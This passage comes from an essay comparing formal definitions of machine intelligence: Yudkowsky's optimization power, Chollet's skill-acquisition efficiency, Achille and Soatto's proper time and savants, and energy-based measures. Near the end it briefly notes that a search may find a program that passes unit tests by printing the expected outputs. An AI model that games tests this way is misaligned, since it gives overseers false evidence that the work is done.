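Hanson was willing to accept bits as the measure of output for the sake of argument. A commenter called Toby was not. He described two tasks in which a program must output 10 million bits. In one, no two neighboring bits may differ, so the only solutions are all 0s and all 1s. In the other, the bits must form an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. There are 2 to the power of 10 million possible outputs and only two solutions to the first task, so solving it takes 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. The song task has far more solutions and earns fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, and writing a good song is hard. (Yudkowsky's reply refers to the first task as the alternating-bits problem. Alternating strings would break Toby's rule, but a task that required them would also have two solutions and the same score.)

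Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it and don't notice the work of inventing the program. For a searcher that could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong", the first task would be harder than the second. He considered impressiveness to humans a more complicated idea that has to be built on top of optimization power. Another commenter replied that the argument works only if the tester gives just those two answers. If the tester scored each string by how close it came, a searcher could correct the bits step by step, and the first task would again be much easier than the song.

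A reader called David made a similar point with landscapes. Finding the top of a single hill seems to take less intelligence than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the two targets are equally small. Yudkowsky said that this was about effort, which depends on who is searching, since a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. He wanted optimization power to leave effort out.

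That is a reasonable defense of optimization power, but the difficulty returns when we divide by resources. A program needs roughly 10 million operations to print 10 million 0s, so it achieves about one bit per operation. Each of the minds in Yudkowsky's example achieves 40 bits per trillion operations, which makes the printing program 25 billion times as efficient. The measure can also underrate a capable system. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is to stop a particular coin from landing heads. It exerts only about one bit of optimization power, even though it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone.

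Yudkowsky would say the printing program fails the "cross-domain" part of his definition because it can't do anything else. But his posts give no rule for combining scores from different domains. Toby asked for a worked example of intelligence, as opposed to optimization power, and said that so far he found the definition no more precise than Legg and Hutter's.

### The supercomputer and the phone

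A later commenter thought Yudkowsky had chosen the wrong quantity. The commenter argued that intelligence, in ordinary English, is a kind of power, and that power differs from efficiency, as it does in engines. Suppose an AI on a supercomputer thinks at a third-grade level, and an AI on a phone thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. People would call the supercomputer's AI more intelligent, but dividing by resources would rank the phone's AI higher unless the supercomputer's output were more than a thousand times greater. Legg and Hutter's rat example supports much the same point.

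Another reader applied Yudkowsky's division to an AI that keeps growing. Suppose each doubling of its optimization power takes three times the resources. After ten doublings, the AI would have 1,024 times its original optimization power and might be able to take over the world, but its intelligence by this definition would be less than 2% of what it was at the start.

Yudkowsky's position allows for this because he keeps both terms. He uses "optimization power" for an agent's raw effect on the world and "intelligence" for how well it uses its resources. In *Optimization* he says that optimization power is enough for discussing whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. This addresses the danger of the growing AI but not the commenter's complaint about ordinary English, which seems to be right.

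The partial ordering gives more sensible results than the division here. The supercomputer and the phone have different budgets, so they can't be ranked until someone runs the phone's program on the supercomputer. If that program then reached a fifth-grade level, most people would probably agree that it was the cleverer one. A commenter suggested that writing a deadline or a budget into the task would also avoid the division. A separate penalty for using resources is then unnecessary, much as Legg and Hutter argued.

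### Using extra resources

Running the phone's program on a bigger machine only helps if the program can use the extra resources. The commenter who noticed the gap in Yudkowsky's example of the two minds suggested that the ability to use different amounts of resources might itself be a dimension of intelligence. Ten times as much memory might overwhelm a human mind, and a human mind with half its computing resources might not work at all. A mind whose output rises and falls smoothly with its resources could reasonably count as superior to one that does better with a particular amount of resources but can't use any other amount.

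Division cannot express this, because it measures a system at only one budget at a time. In a production function, scalability is the shape of the curve. The exponent on C is 1/2 for M and 1 for N, so doubling the compute doubles N's output but raises M's by only about 41%. This example illustrates Hanson's problem of deciding which feature is the intelligence, since M has the larger multiplier, 12 against 8, and N has the larger exponent. As with systems A and B earlier, which one matters more depends on the budget. But scalability can't be the whole of intelligence, because a system can double its output with every doubling of compute and still achieve almost nothing at any budget its owner can afford.

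### Later uses of the definition

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, adopted the division as the institute's working definition despite Yudkowsky's doubts about it. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) begins with Legg and Hutter's definition and praises it for measuring performance, since people usually care whether an AI can replace workers or improve itself, not how it does so. Muehlhauser then takes resources into account. If two agents are equally able to get what they want and one needs far more resources, the other seems to be "optimizing more intelligently". He calls the definition imprecise and suggests in a footnote that one could average optimization power over a standard set of preferences and environments, giving more weight to those that matter to people, and apply a penalty for resource use. The penalty could be a subtraction instead of a division, but then somebody would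 have to decide how many operations one bit of optimization is worth, which is Yudkowsky's valuation problem again.

The definition was also easy to forget. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had used it a year earlier in a paper on the intelligence explosion, the idea that a sufficiently advanced AI could design a better AI, which could then design an even better one. In the online discussion of *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon Intelligence Explosion*, a reader objected to a passage on increased computational resources, arguing that by the paper's own definition, more resources should increase an AI's optimization power, not its intelligence.

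In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) still defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, but he warns that he invented the definition for other purposes and that it might not suit this subject. The size of a target does not correspond very directly to most of what historians can observe. He prefers to ask about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more work an AI can do after it puts its work into improving its own hardware or algorithms.

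One pessimistic answer is that returns on self-improvement are logarithmic. Suppose investing 1,024 units of work yields a gain of log₂ 1,024, or 10 units. Reinvesting those 10 units as well raises the gain only to log₂ 1,034, or about 10.01, and the next round adds almost nothing, so the process fizzles out. If each round instead yields more than the work put into it, growth continues and may become very fast. Yudkowsky takes some of his evidence from chess. As computing power grows exponentially, the number of moves ahead that a fixed chess program can search grows linearly, and so, apparently, does its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. He also notes that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware.

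These are questions about a production function with hardware and algorithms as inputs, so by 2013 Yudkowsky was using terms close to those Hanson had recommended. He proposed that each side write down its return-on-investment curves formally, so that historical evidence could count against them. Researchers still disagree about how far better software can replace compute in AI progress. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Some experts expect AI systems that improve their own software to set off explosive progress, while others expect new algorithms to become harder to find, or to depend on compute that developers cannot expand as easily.

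## Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency: charging for knowledge and experience

Yudkowsky wanted to measure a system's intelligence relative to all the resources it uses, but François Chollet counts only information and leaves out compute. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) counts what a system knows at the start, which he calls priors, and what it learns from practice, which he calls experience. By his definition, an intelligent system needs little of either to become skilled at unfamiliar tasks.

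### How to buy skill

Chollet argues that skill alone is no evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like, for example by building in knowledge. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need general abilities such as planning and learning to play chess well, because people use them to play. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 without those abilities, and what its builders had learned was of little use for anything except similar board games. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and a person who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for a machine, since its engineers may have supplied the knowledge. In that case the skill comes from the engineers' intelligence, and the program has none of its own.

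Like Wang, Chollet rejects the complaint that people change the standard for intelligence whenever a computer solves a problem. He thinks the complaint confuses the process of finding a solution with the resulting program.

The other way to increase a system's skill is to add training data. Chollet describes a simple program that stores every situation it has seen together with the right action. In a new situation, it copies the action stored with the most similar one. The program barely generalizes, but it can master any video game for which developers can generate unlimited examples. His real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people below champion level found reliable ways to beat it within days. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of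 more than 100.

Skilled systems may still be intelligent, and Chollet says that a machine that learns from data may well be. But we cannot tell whether a system is intelligent from a high score on a task that its developers knew about in advance.

### The definition and the formula

Chollet separates an intelligent system from the *skill program* it produces. For example, an algorithm that trains game-playing networks is an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game is a skill program. During training, the system receives situations from the task, gets feedback on its responses and updates itself. Its final skill program then responds to new situations without further help from the system. Skill is the program's average score on these new situations, so it is a property of the program, not the system.

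Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for priors, experience and generalization difficulty. The scope is the set of tasks that the system can learn and that the person measuring it cares about. Each task has a threshold, the skill level at which it counts as solved.

The other terms use Kolmogorov complexity, which Chollet writes as H. He also needs H(a | b), the length of the shortest program that produces a when it has b to work from. If b already contains most of a, this is small. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the threshold. Then

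priors = [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] ÷ H(S),

which is the share of the solution that the system already contains. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task costs almost nothing.

Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and has not yet absorbed. At each step, it is the amount that the new data could tell the system about the solution:

experience = Σ [H(S | current system) − H(S | current system, new data)] ÷ H(S).

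If one system learns all it needs in 10 steps and another needs 100 steps of the same material, the formula counts 10 steps against the first and 100 against the second. It doesn't count noise or repetition of what the system has already learned.

Generalization difficulty measures how far the new situations differ from the training. Let T be the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. Then

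generalization difficulty = H(S | T, starting system) ÷ H(S).

This is zero if T also works on the new situations. In Chollet's example, the training data are two points on a number line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero", but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right, because it keeps information that the shortest rule discards.

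The whole formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of { v × θ × Σ P(C) × [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)] },

where v is the value of solving the task and θ is the skill threshold. C is a curriculum, meaning a particular course of training, and P(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the threshold, so a system that often fails to learn loses part of its score. A second version of the formula uses the best skill the system can reach instead of a threshold.

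### Two learners and a cheat

In an invented example, a task's shortest solution is 100 bits long. Two learners start with 10 of those bits and must learn the other 90. The fast learner learns each bit the first time it sees it, so it needs 90 bits of experience. The slow learner has to see each bit 11 times, and the bit counts as new every time, so it needs 990 bits. A third system has the complete solution built in. All three always reach the threshold, v and θ are both 1, and the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for the two learners.

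| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Built-in solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 10 bits | 10 bits | 100 bits |
| Experience | 90 bits | 990 bits | 0 bits |
| Priors + experience, divided by 100 bits | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Score** | **0.5** | **0.05** | **0** |

The fast learner scores ten times higher than the slow one, and would still do so if it had used a million times as much compute.

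The third system shows why the formula needs generalization difficulty. It uses 100 bits in total, the same as the fast learner, so dividing by priors and experience alone would not distinguish them. It scores zero because it starts with the answer and has nothing left to work out.

Dividing by resources was a problem for Yudkowsky's definition because a rock uses none. The threshold version of Chollet's formula avoids this because a rock never solves a task and so scores zero.

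### What Chollet says about compute, time and energy

After giving the formula, Chollet says it covers only efficiency in the use of information, which he considered the "most actionable and relevant angle today" for AI research. He lists other kinds of efficiency that researchers could add, for example as a penalty term:

- the compute that a skill program uses when it runs, which matters if training data is plentiful but inference is expensive;
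- the compute that the system uses to produce the skill program, which matters if training is expensive;
- the time the system takes to produce it;
- the energy that goes into training, producing the skill program or running it, especially in animals;
- the risk of gathering experience, since an animal that seeks out novelty may learn faster but also put itself in danger.

He gives no formula for any of these, but he expects them to become relevant in specialized applications and encourages others to write definitions that include them. He also remarks that efficiency with information is often a proxy for efficiency with energy and risk, though he does not say this about compute. The proxy presumably works because a system that needs less practice uses less energy and spends less time in danger.

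### Comparison with universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, also leaves out the agent's compute, but unlike Chollet's, it doesn't penalize built-in knowledge. It depends only on how an agent acts, so an agent that knows the best actions from the start does at least as well as one that has to discover them. Ned Block's gigantic table of replies can earn a high score on universal intelligence, but it would score about zero on Chollet's formula because all its skill is built in.

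Both measures give fast learners higher scores. Universal intelligence does so because fast learners collect more reward. Chollet's threshold formula leaves out rewards during training and instead lowers the score for the information the agent receives. If two agents learn equally quickly but one makes mistakes that lose more reward on the way, only universal intelligence gives them different scores. AIXI, which tops Legg and Hutter's scale, would probably do well on Chollet's too, because it learns quickly and neither measure penalizes computation.

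Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks should count. They include every computable environment, whereas he thinks a human frame of reference is necessary. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, and fit people can also swim across lakes and climb Mount Everest, but no level of fitness would let them survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

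Chollet admits that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", so whoever chooses the tasks and their values partly decides the ranking. Legg and Hutter's definition has much the same problem with the choice of reference machine.

### Objections to the definition

*On the universal definition of intelligence* claims that learning efficiency, as Chollet understands it, assumes unlimited data and computing resources. Chollet's text contradicts the claim about data. His formula counts experience against a system, and he warns that developers can obtain skill through unlimited training data. He also wants tests to require only a human-scale amount of practice. The claim about compute is closer to the truth, because the formula doesn't penalize a system for how much compute it uses. But omitting compute from the formula doesn't mean assuming it is unlimited, and Chollet names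 it as a factor others might add.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* also objects that learning curves can cross, which makes it hard to give each student a single learning rate. One student may learn quickly until mastering 90% of the material and then slow down, while another starts slowly but is faster after that point. Chollet asks for comparisons at a fixed level of skill, so he can still rank the students at any given level. The ranking may change with the level, as it did for systems A and B.

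A harder objection from the same work is that children learn better than adults in many studies, which would mean that people become less intelligent as they grow up. The formula could well give this result, because it counts everything relevant that adults already know against them. Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. Chollet's measure concerns fluid intelligence, but the everyday use of "intelligence" covers both.

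Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, a dialogue with a former student, makes a more general objection. He accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. He also quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who asks what real-world phenomenon the model is supposed to describe. This would not trouble Chollet much, since he says he only wants to give researchers a useful goal, not the one true definition. But the objection does count against anyone who treats a score on his measure as a measure of intelligence in general. Gurevich also includes using less compute among the aspects of skill-acquisition efficiency, so even a sympathetic reader may expect the term to cover more than Chollet's formula does.

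Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several families of definitions of artificial general intelligence. One criticism of Chollet's family is that the ARC tests, the grid puzzles he designed to put his ideas into practice, might measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. Defenders answer that the puzzles are deliberately varied and easy for people, so a system that fails them must have a real gap in its abilities. Aguilera Briones finds this answer reasonable, but it explains only what failure means. A system that passes may have practiced on huge numbers of similar puzzles, in which case Chollet's own argument that extensive training can produce skill without general intelligence applies to his tests. Aguilera Briones asks designers to check whether success on a test correlates with success at real-world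 tasks, which is the right way to settle the matter. The objection doesn't apply to Chollet's formula itself, because its scope can include any kind of task.

### Nobody can count the bits

Gurevich finds the mathematics unconvincing. Like universal intelligence, generalization difficulty depends on the choice of programming language, and because it is a ratio of two complexities, switching languages can change it a great deal. In his example, the ratio is 1 bit to 100, or 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, it becomes 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost 1.

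In the longer language, the invented fast learner still scores ten times as much as the slow one, because the extra million bits cancel when the formula subtracts one complexity from another to find priors and experience. But they do not cancel in the generalization difficulty, so the fast learner's score rises to about 10,000. The system with the built-in solution rises from zero to almost exactly the same score, so the formula no longer penalizes it for starting with the solution.

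Nobody would choose such a language, and Gurevich grants that researchers could in principle choose a sensible one in advance. He adds that no computable function can estimate the true complexities to within a fixed error in every case. He regards the formalism as a source of inspiration and thinks that Chollet's approach does not really depend on it.

Chollet accepts that fully quantifying a system's priors would be "generally impractical". He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, listing those priors, and measuring which system needs less experience to reach the same skill.

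This is hard to do with a large language model, because its training text may include tasks closely related to the test task, and nobody knows how many bits of the solution those tasks supplied. It is also unclear whether the training text counts as priors or experience. The formula counts every repetition the model needed if the text is experience, but only what the model retained if the text is part of the priors. The slow learner's total would fall from 1,000 bits to 100 if measurement began after its training.

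### How much language a child needs

Researchers therefore use rougher measures, such as the number of words in the training data. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) estimates that a child needs fewer than 100 million words of language. Large language models typically require 1,000 to 10,000 times as many and still do worse than people on many tests. That estimate dates from 2023. Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). A model trained on 10 trillion words would have had 100,000 times as many as the child.

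The comparison is not entirely fair to the models. Word counts include repetition and irrelevant text, which Chollet would not count as experience. A large model also learns about law, chemistry and programming, which a young child does not, so the two have not acquired the same skills.

Defenders of the models often reply that children do not start from nothing, because evolution shaped the human brain over a very long time, and that this contribution must count as priors. Chollet agrees, and relies on the theory of Core Knowledge, according to which infants are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. But he doubts that there is much more. Evolution encodes information in genes very slowly, and only about things that affect survival or reproduction and stay the same for long periods, which rules out anything as recent as English vocabulary.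 People also share most of this core knowledge with other primates.

The formula counts the information a newborn has against it, but not all the organisms that lived and died while evolution produced that information. The penalty for evolution's contribution is therefore much smaller than it would be for Yudkowsky, who counted all the time and trials natural selection used.

An inherited talent for learning is harder to classify. Chollet says built-in strategies for turning experience into knowledge *are* intelligence, so a measure should not correct for them. But his formula does not separate them from other priors, because it counts any information in the starting system that helps to describe the solution. He admits that the boundary between the two is fluid. If evolution mainly gave children a good way of learning, that would explain why they need so few words, but it would not make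 them any less intelligent by his definition.

### BabyLM

BabyLM is an annual competition to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. The main track, called Strict, limits training data to 100 million words, and a smaller track limits it to 10 million.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results for new entries against GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which the organizers retrained as a baseline. With 100 million words of training data, GPT-BERT's best version scored 63.0 on a set of language tasks, and the best new entry scored 58.4. With 10 million words, the best new entry narrowly beat GPT-BERT, 58.3 to 57.3. GPT-BERT therefore gained less than six points from ten times as many words and a model about four times as large.

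Some of the models nearly matched a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a slightly different ungrammatical one. On GLUE, a broader set of language-understanding tasks, every model scored below people. Charpentier and colleagues also gave an award to a paper that tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for instance by saying something irrelevant. It found that models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children. Models seem able to learn much of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, but not everything that children learn along with it.

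Children also see and hear the world they are learning to talk about, so BabyLM added a track with pictures. The track had only one entry in 2025, which scored below the baselines. The organizers think the image data they supplied may have held it back.

The organizers had hoped to test the models through prompts, without extra training for each task, but found that models trained on so little text could not robustly learn from examples in a prompt. The organizers cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Learning from a few examples is very close to what Chollet means by intelligence. Language models seem to acquire this ability from experience, and they need far more experience than a child gets.

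BabyLM controls compute only loosely. Since 2025, models in the Strict track may see at most a billion words during training, or ten passes over 100 million words. The organizers introduced this limit partly because extra passes had improved results in 2024, which favored teams with more compute. However, *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the main tracks still do not limit FLOPs, so a team can use a bigger model or do more calculation per word. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and scores in the two text-only tracks, although the relationship had been stronger the year before. Those tracks had only 22 models, with many different designs, so this is weak evidence that compute doesn't matter. A fourth round, under way in 2026, adds a multilingual track, as described in its call for papers, *BabyLM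 Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026).

### Larger models learn more from each example

Comparisons of similar models at different sizes give clearer evidence that compute helps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2020 finding by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that larger models make smaller prediction errors than smaller models trained on the same number of tokens, and need fewer tokens to reach a given level of error.

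*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found the same pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. Among models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger ones learned more from the same number of different mathematics problems, though the gains from size began to shrink above 32 billion parameters.

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) finds that a small model can sometimes catch up with a larger one by training on more data. But the paper's formula for how error falls with model size and data implies that a small model misses part of what a larger one learns, even with infinite data.

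This evidence concerns only the sample-efficiency part of Chollet's measure, because the test material resembles the training material and so requires little generalization. It still points to an omission in his formula, which does not count compute. Suppose that a model with ten times as many parameters needs only a third as many tokens to reach the same error. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it uses about 3.3 times as much compute. If tokens stand in for experience and priors are negligible, the larger model scores three times as high on Chollet's formula, even though it is less than a third as efficient with compute. Chollet objected that developers could increase a system's skill by giving it more data, but they can apparently also increase its sample efficiency by using more compute.

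## Intelligence as time or energy saved

Chollet's formula ignores compute, but when a computer can check the answers to a problem, time is the only thing that learning can save. A proof checker can verify a proof, for example, and unit tests can check whether a program gives the right outputs for a set of inputs. A system that tries every possible proof, starting with the shortest, will eventually find a valid one if one exists, even if the system has learned no mathematics. The search may take an extremely long time, because the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of length.

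Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto, who work at Amazon Web Services, built a theory of learning on this observation. They conclude that researchers should measure intelligent behavior by success per unit of time or compute. Other researchers have proposed definitions that penalize energy use.

### Universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described universal search, a method that can solve any problem whose answers a computer can check. It runs all possible programs in parallel and checks whatever they output. Shorter programs get more time: each extra bit of length halves a program's share, so a program of ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the total. Suppose some program A, which is ℓ(A) bits long, solves the problem in time T_A. By the time universal search has run A for that long, it has spent 2^ℓ(A) times as much on everything together. Its total time is therefore

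T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A.

A fuller version of the bound includes another constant for the overhead of simulating A. The bound holds for every program A that solves the problem, including the fastest, even if nobody knows what A is. The factor 2^ℓ(A) doesn't depend on the size or difficulty of the particular case.

But this factor can be impractically large. If A is 40 bits long and takes a microsecond to run, universal search can take up to 2⁴⁰ microseconds, or about 13 days. Most useful programs are much longer than 40 bits, which is only five bytes. For a 1,000-bit solver, the factor is about 10³⁰¹.

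In 1984 Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, pointed out that experience can shorten the search. If the solutions to earlier problems share pieces of code, the searcher can give those pieces short names, which makes new programs that use them shorter. Suppose past data supply 30 of the 40 bits needed to specify a program. The search for the remaining 10 bits takes at most 1,024 microseconds, or about a millisecond. The data make the searcher faster but no more accurate, since it would have found the answer anyway.

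The logarithm of the bound is ℓ(A) + log₂ T_A. This combines length and running time as Levin's Kt complexity does, but here the running time is the solver's, not the environment's.

### Proper time

Levin and Solomonoff wrote about ordinary computer programs. A language model instead writes out a chain of reasoning and chooses each token partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2026) extends the theory to systems like this.

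They first need to define how long such a system takes. The length of a successful attempt is misleading because a lucky guess can make it very short. In their example, a machine must find a string of n bits by trial and error. It can try all 2ⁿ strings, or it can guess the first k bits and try every way of completing them. The second method takes only 2^(n−k) steps but succeeds only once in 2ᵏ runs. Dividing each method's time by its probability of success gives 2ⁿ for both, even though a successful run of the second is shorter.

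Achille and Soatto therefore define *proper time* as

τ = the minimum of T(h) ÷ ν(h) over all successful chains h,

where T(h) is the length of the chain in tokens and ν(h) is the probability that the model writes it. Many different chains usually succeed, so a more general version divides a cutoff length by the probability of success within that length, and uses whichever cutoff gives the lowest result. Suppose a model solves a problem within 1,000 tokens on 2% of attempts and within 4,000 tokens on half of them. The first cutoff gives 50,000 tokens and the second gives 8,000, so the longer attempts are the better choice.

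The average length of an attempt would not work as a definition, because it is infinite if the model has even a tiny chance of going on forever. For the same reason, a model that writes until it finishes is not an efficient solver. Achille and Soatto put the model inside a search procedure that keeps several unfinished chains and always extends the one with the lowest ratio of length to probability. It finds a solution after at most τ extensions but may have to store up to τ unfinished chains in memory. Restarting the model on a suitable schedule uses less memory and takes longer only by a logarithmic factor. Both methods require the agent to be able to return to an earlier state, which is easy when it is testing code in isolation but impossible once it has sent an email.

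### Information as speed

A chain that the model writes with probability ν(h) takes ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h) bits to encode, so unlikely chains have long codes. For a single successful chain, proper time is then 2^ℓ(h) × T(h), which resembles Levin's bound. Training on data D changes the model's probabilities, and the code length becomes ℓ(h | D). The chain has as many tokens as before, so T(h) cancels when we compare the two times:

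log₂ (speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h | D) = I(h : D).

I(h : D) is the information that the solution and the data share, as measured by the model. Each shared bit doubles the speed of the search. A prompt has the same effect as training data, so a hint containing ten relevant bits makes the search about 1,000 times faster.

Achille and Soatto admit that this theorem follows from their definition of proper time by simple algebra. It restates how much training has raised the probability of the solution. Their stronger statement is about the best speed-up any solver could get from the data. It replaces the model with an ideal compressor, so I(h : D) becomes a difference between two Kolmogorov complexities. Nobody can compute these in general, so a developer can't use the theorem to predict how much a particular dataset will speed up a solver.

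The complexity of the data's source sets another limit. Suppose past and future solutions are independent draws from the same source, q. Past solutions can then help with a new one only by revealing something about q. The shortest program that describes q has K(q) bits, so

log₂ (speed-up) ≤ K(q).

If a 20-bit program describes the source, no amount of data can make the search more than about a million times faster.

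Simple sources therefore leave little to learn. In the extreme case, a source produces each solution with a probability of roughly 2 to the power of −K, the weighting that Legg and Hutter use to favor simple environments. The individual solutions can be very complex, but a few lines of code define the source, so past solutions are almost no help in finding the next one. This does not contradict Occam's razor, which is a guide to which explanation will be right about new cases. When a checker guarantees the right answer, a system does not risk being wrong about new cases and can benefit from memorizing as much as possible.

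Achille and Soatto give the example of an animal that remembers how fast a feather falls. The rule would be wrong in a vacuum, but working out the answer from the laws of physics might take too long to be useful. A system with the solution built in scores zero on Chollet's measure, but under this definition it has the shortest possible search.

### From training data to inference time

If K(q) is finite, the benefit of more data must eventually level off. Achille and Soatto assume that with human text it does not. They rely on Hilberg's law, under which the information that the first n tokens of a text share with the next n grows in proportion to n^β, where β is between 0 and 1. They cite an estimate for β of about 0.8 in natural language.

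They generalize the law to passages of different lengths, then treat the training data as the first passage and the solution as the second. For a solution of T tokens and a much larger training set of n tokens, they get

log₂ (speed-up) ≈ T^β − β × T ÷ n^(1−β).

The first term is the most that unlimited data could provide, and the second is the shortfall from having only n tokens. With β = 0.8 and a 10,000-token solution, and leaving out a constant of proportionality, the formula gives:

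| Training tokens | Maximum | Shortfall | Log₂ of speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,585 | 800 | 785 |
| 10 billion | 1,585 | 80 | 1,505 |
| 1,000 trillion | 1,585 | 8 | 1,577 |

Making the shortfall ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as much data. The maximum rises with T, so learning helps most with problems that have long solutions.

The paper's numerical example seems to contain a mistake. To keep the shortfall below a fixed size, the training set must grow in proportion to T^(1/(1−β)), which is the fifth power of T when β is 0.8. Achille and Soatto give this rule, but in their example they use a power of 1.25 and conclude that a 10,000-token solution needs about 100,000 training tokens. According to the table, training on that many tokens achieves only about half of the maximum. They do call the figure a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch, partly because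 its training text differs from the problems it will face and partly because it must see a fact several times to learn that the fact is useful.

Achille and Soatto derived a power law for speed by assuming one for the data, and they report no experiments. They therefore overstate their result when they say it gives a strong theoretical justification for the power laws that other researchers have observed in reasoning models. They do offer a plausible mechanism, which they illustrate with an artificial source that has an endless list of fixed facts, some of which appear in its output far more often than others. A learner quickly memorizes the common facts but keeps meeting rarer ones, so it always has more to learn.

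### Savants

Time limits force a system to learn. If a search would take 2⁴⁰ steps without any learning and the system may use only 2¹⁰, it must get at least 30 bits from data. With 2³⁰ steps it needs only 10 bits, and with 2⁴⁰ it needs none. In general,

bits needed ≥ log₂ (steps without learning) − log₂ (steps allowed).

Achille and Soatto consider a model that is rewarded only for correct answers, with no penalty for using compute. It has to learn how to run a universal search, and can then answer everything by brute force. In chess, for instance, searching through every continuation will eventually find the best move, and training only makes the search faster. They call such a system a *savant*.

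Achille and Soatto expect a model to learn more at first as developers add parameters and time. Once the model can solve every problem within its budget, more time lets it replace learning with search, so it could learn less and less while its score stays perfect. They therefore think that graphs of accuracy against model size can mislead people about progress toward superintelligence, and they recommend measuring "success rate per unit time/computing" instead.

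A plain ratio has the problem we met with Yudkowsky's division by resources: a system could earn a high rate by answering only easy questions. Achille and Soatto's own mathematics mostly uses subtraction. They define the net value of a search as

J = R − λ × T,

where R is the reward for the best answer so far, T is the compute time spent and λ is a price that the user chooses. Suppose a perfect answer is worth 1, and another attempt costs 0.05 and has a 20% chance of producing one. If the best answer so far is worth 0.6, the attempt has an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and is worth making. If the best answer is worth 0.8, the expected gain is only 0.04, so the system should stop. The two are equal at 0.75. The economist Martin Weitzman proved in 1979 that comparing thresholds like this one gives the best possible policy when the options are independent and their odds are known. A real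 agent would have to learn to forecast the odds.

The savant theorem shows only that brute force is *one* of the best strategies when taking longer carries no penalty. Many other strategies also earn a perfect reward, including some that learn a great deal, and the theorem does not establish which of them training would produce. The formula for the bits needed gives only a minimum, so a model with a generous budget may still learn more than it has to. The claim that a system without learned information lacks intelligence is an interpretation, not a theorem. Wang would accept it because he thinks a system with sufficient resources merely computes, but Legg and Hutter would not, because their definition does not require efficiency.

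In practice, compute is always limited, and it is a poor substitute for learning. A tenfold increase in compute replaces only about 3.3 bits of learned information. The largest training runs use around 10²⁶ operations, or about 2⁸⁶, so using that much compute on a single problem, at one operation per step, could replace at most 86 bits. A 10,000-token solution takes 1,000 bits even if a trained model can encode it at a tenth of a bit per token. The pure savant is therefore impractical for problems with long solutions. Achille and Soatto also note that developers already train many reasoning models to get high rewards with less inference time.

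The need for a checker is a more serious limitation. Achille and Soatto call it "admittedly narrow", since most real problems also involve uncertainty that a system must reduce by learning from data. For example, no program can confirm that a business plan is good, so an exhaustive search can't recognize the right one. Even with a checker, if it is imperfect, a search that tries the shortest programs first may find one that passes the unit tests by printing the expected outputs before it finds one that does the job. In such cases, learning affects whether the answer is right as well as how quickly the system finds it.

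### Watts per unit of intelligence

Measuring energy instead of time avoids favoring a system just because it runs many processors at once. It also gives computation, memory and movement a common unit, which Yudkowsky's division lacked, but it doesn't account for the data a system uses.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, starts from Legg and Hutter's measure but replaces their infinite set of environments with a finite list of tasks. A system's intelligence, I, is its weighted total score on them. The energy measure is

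Φ = P ÷ I,

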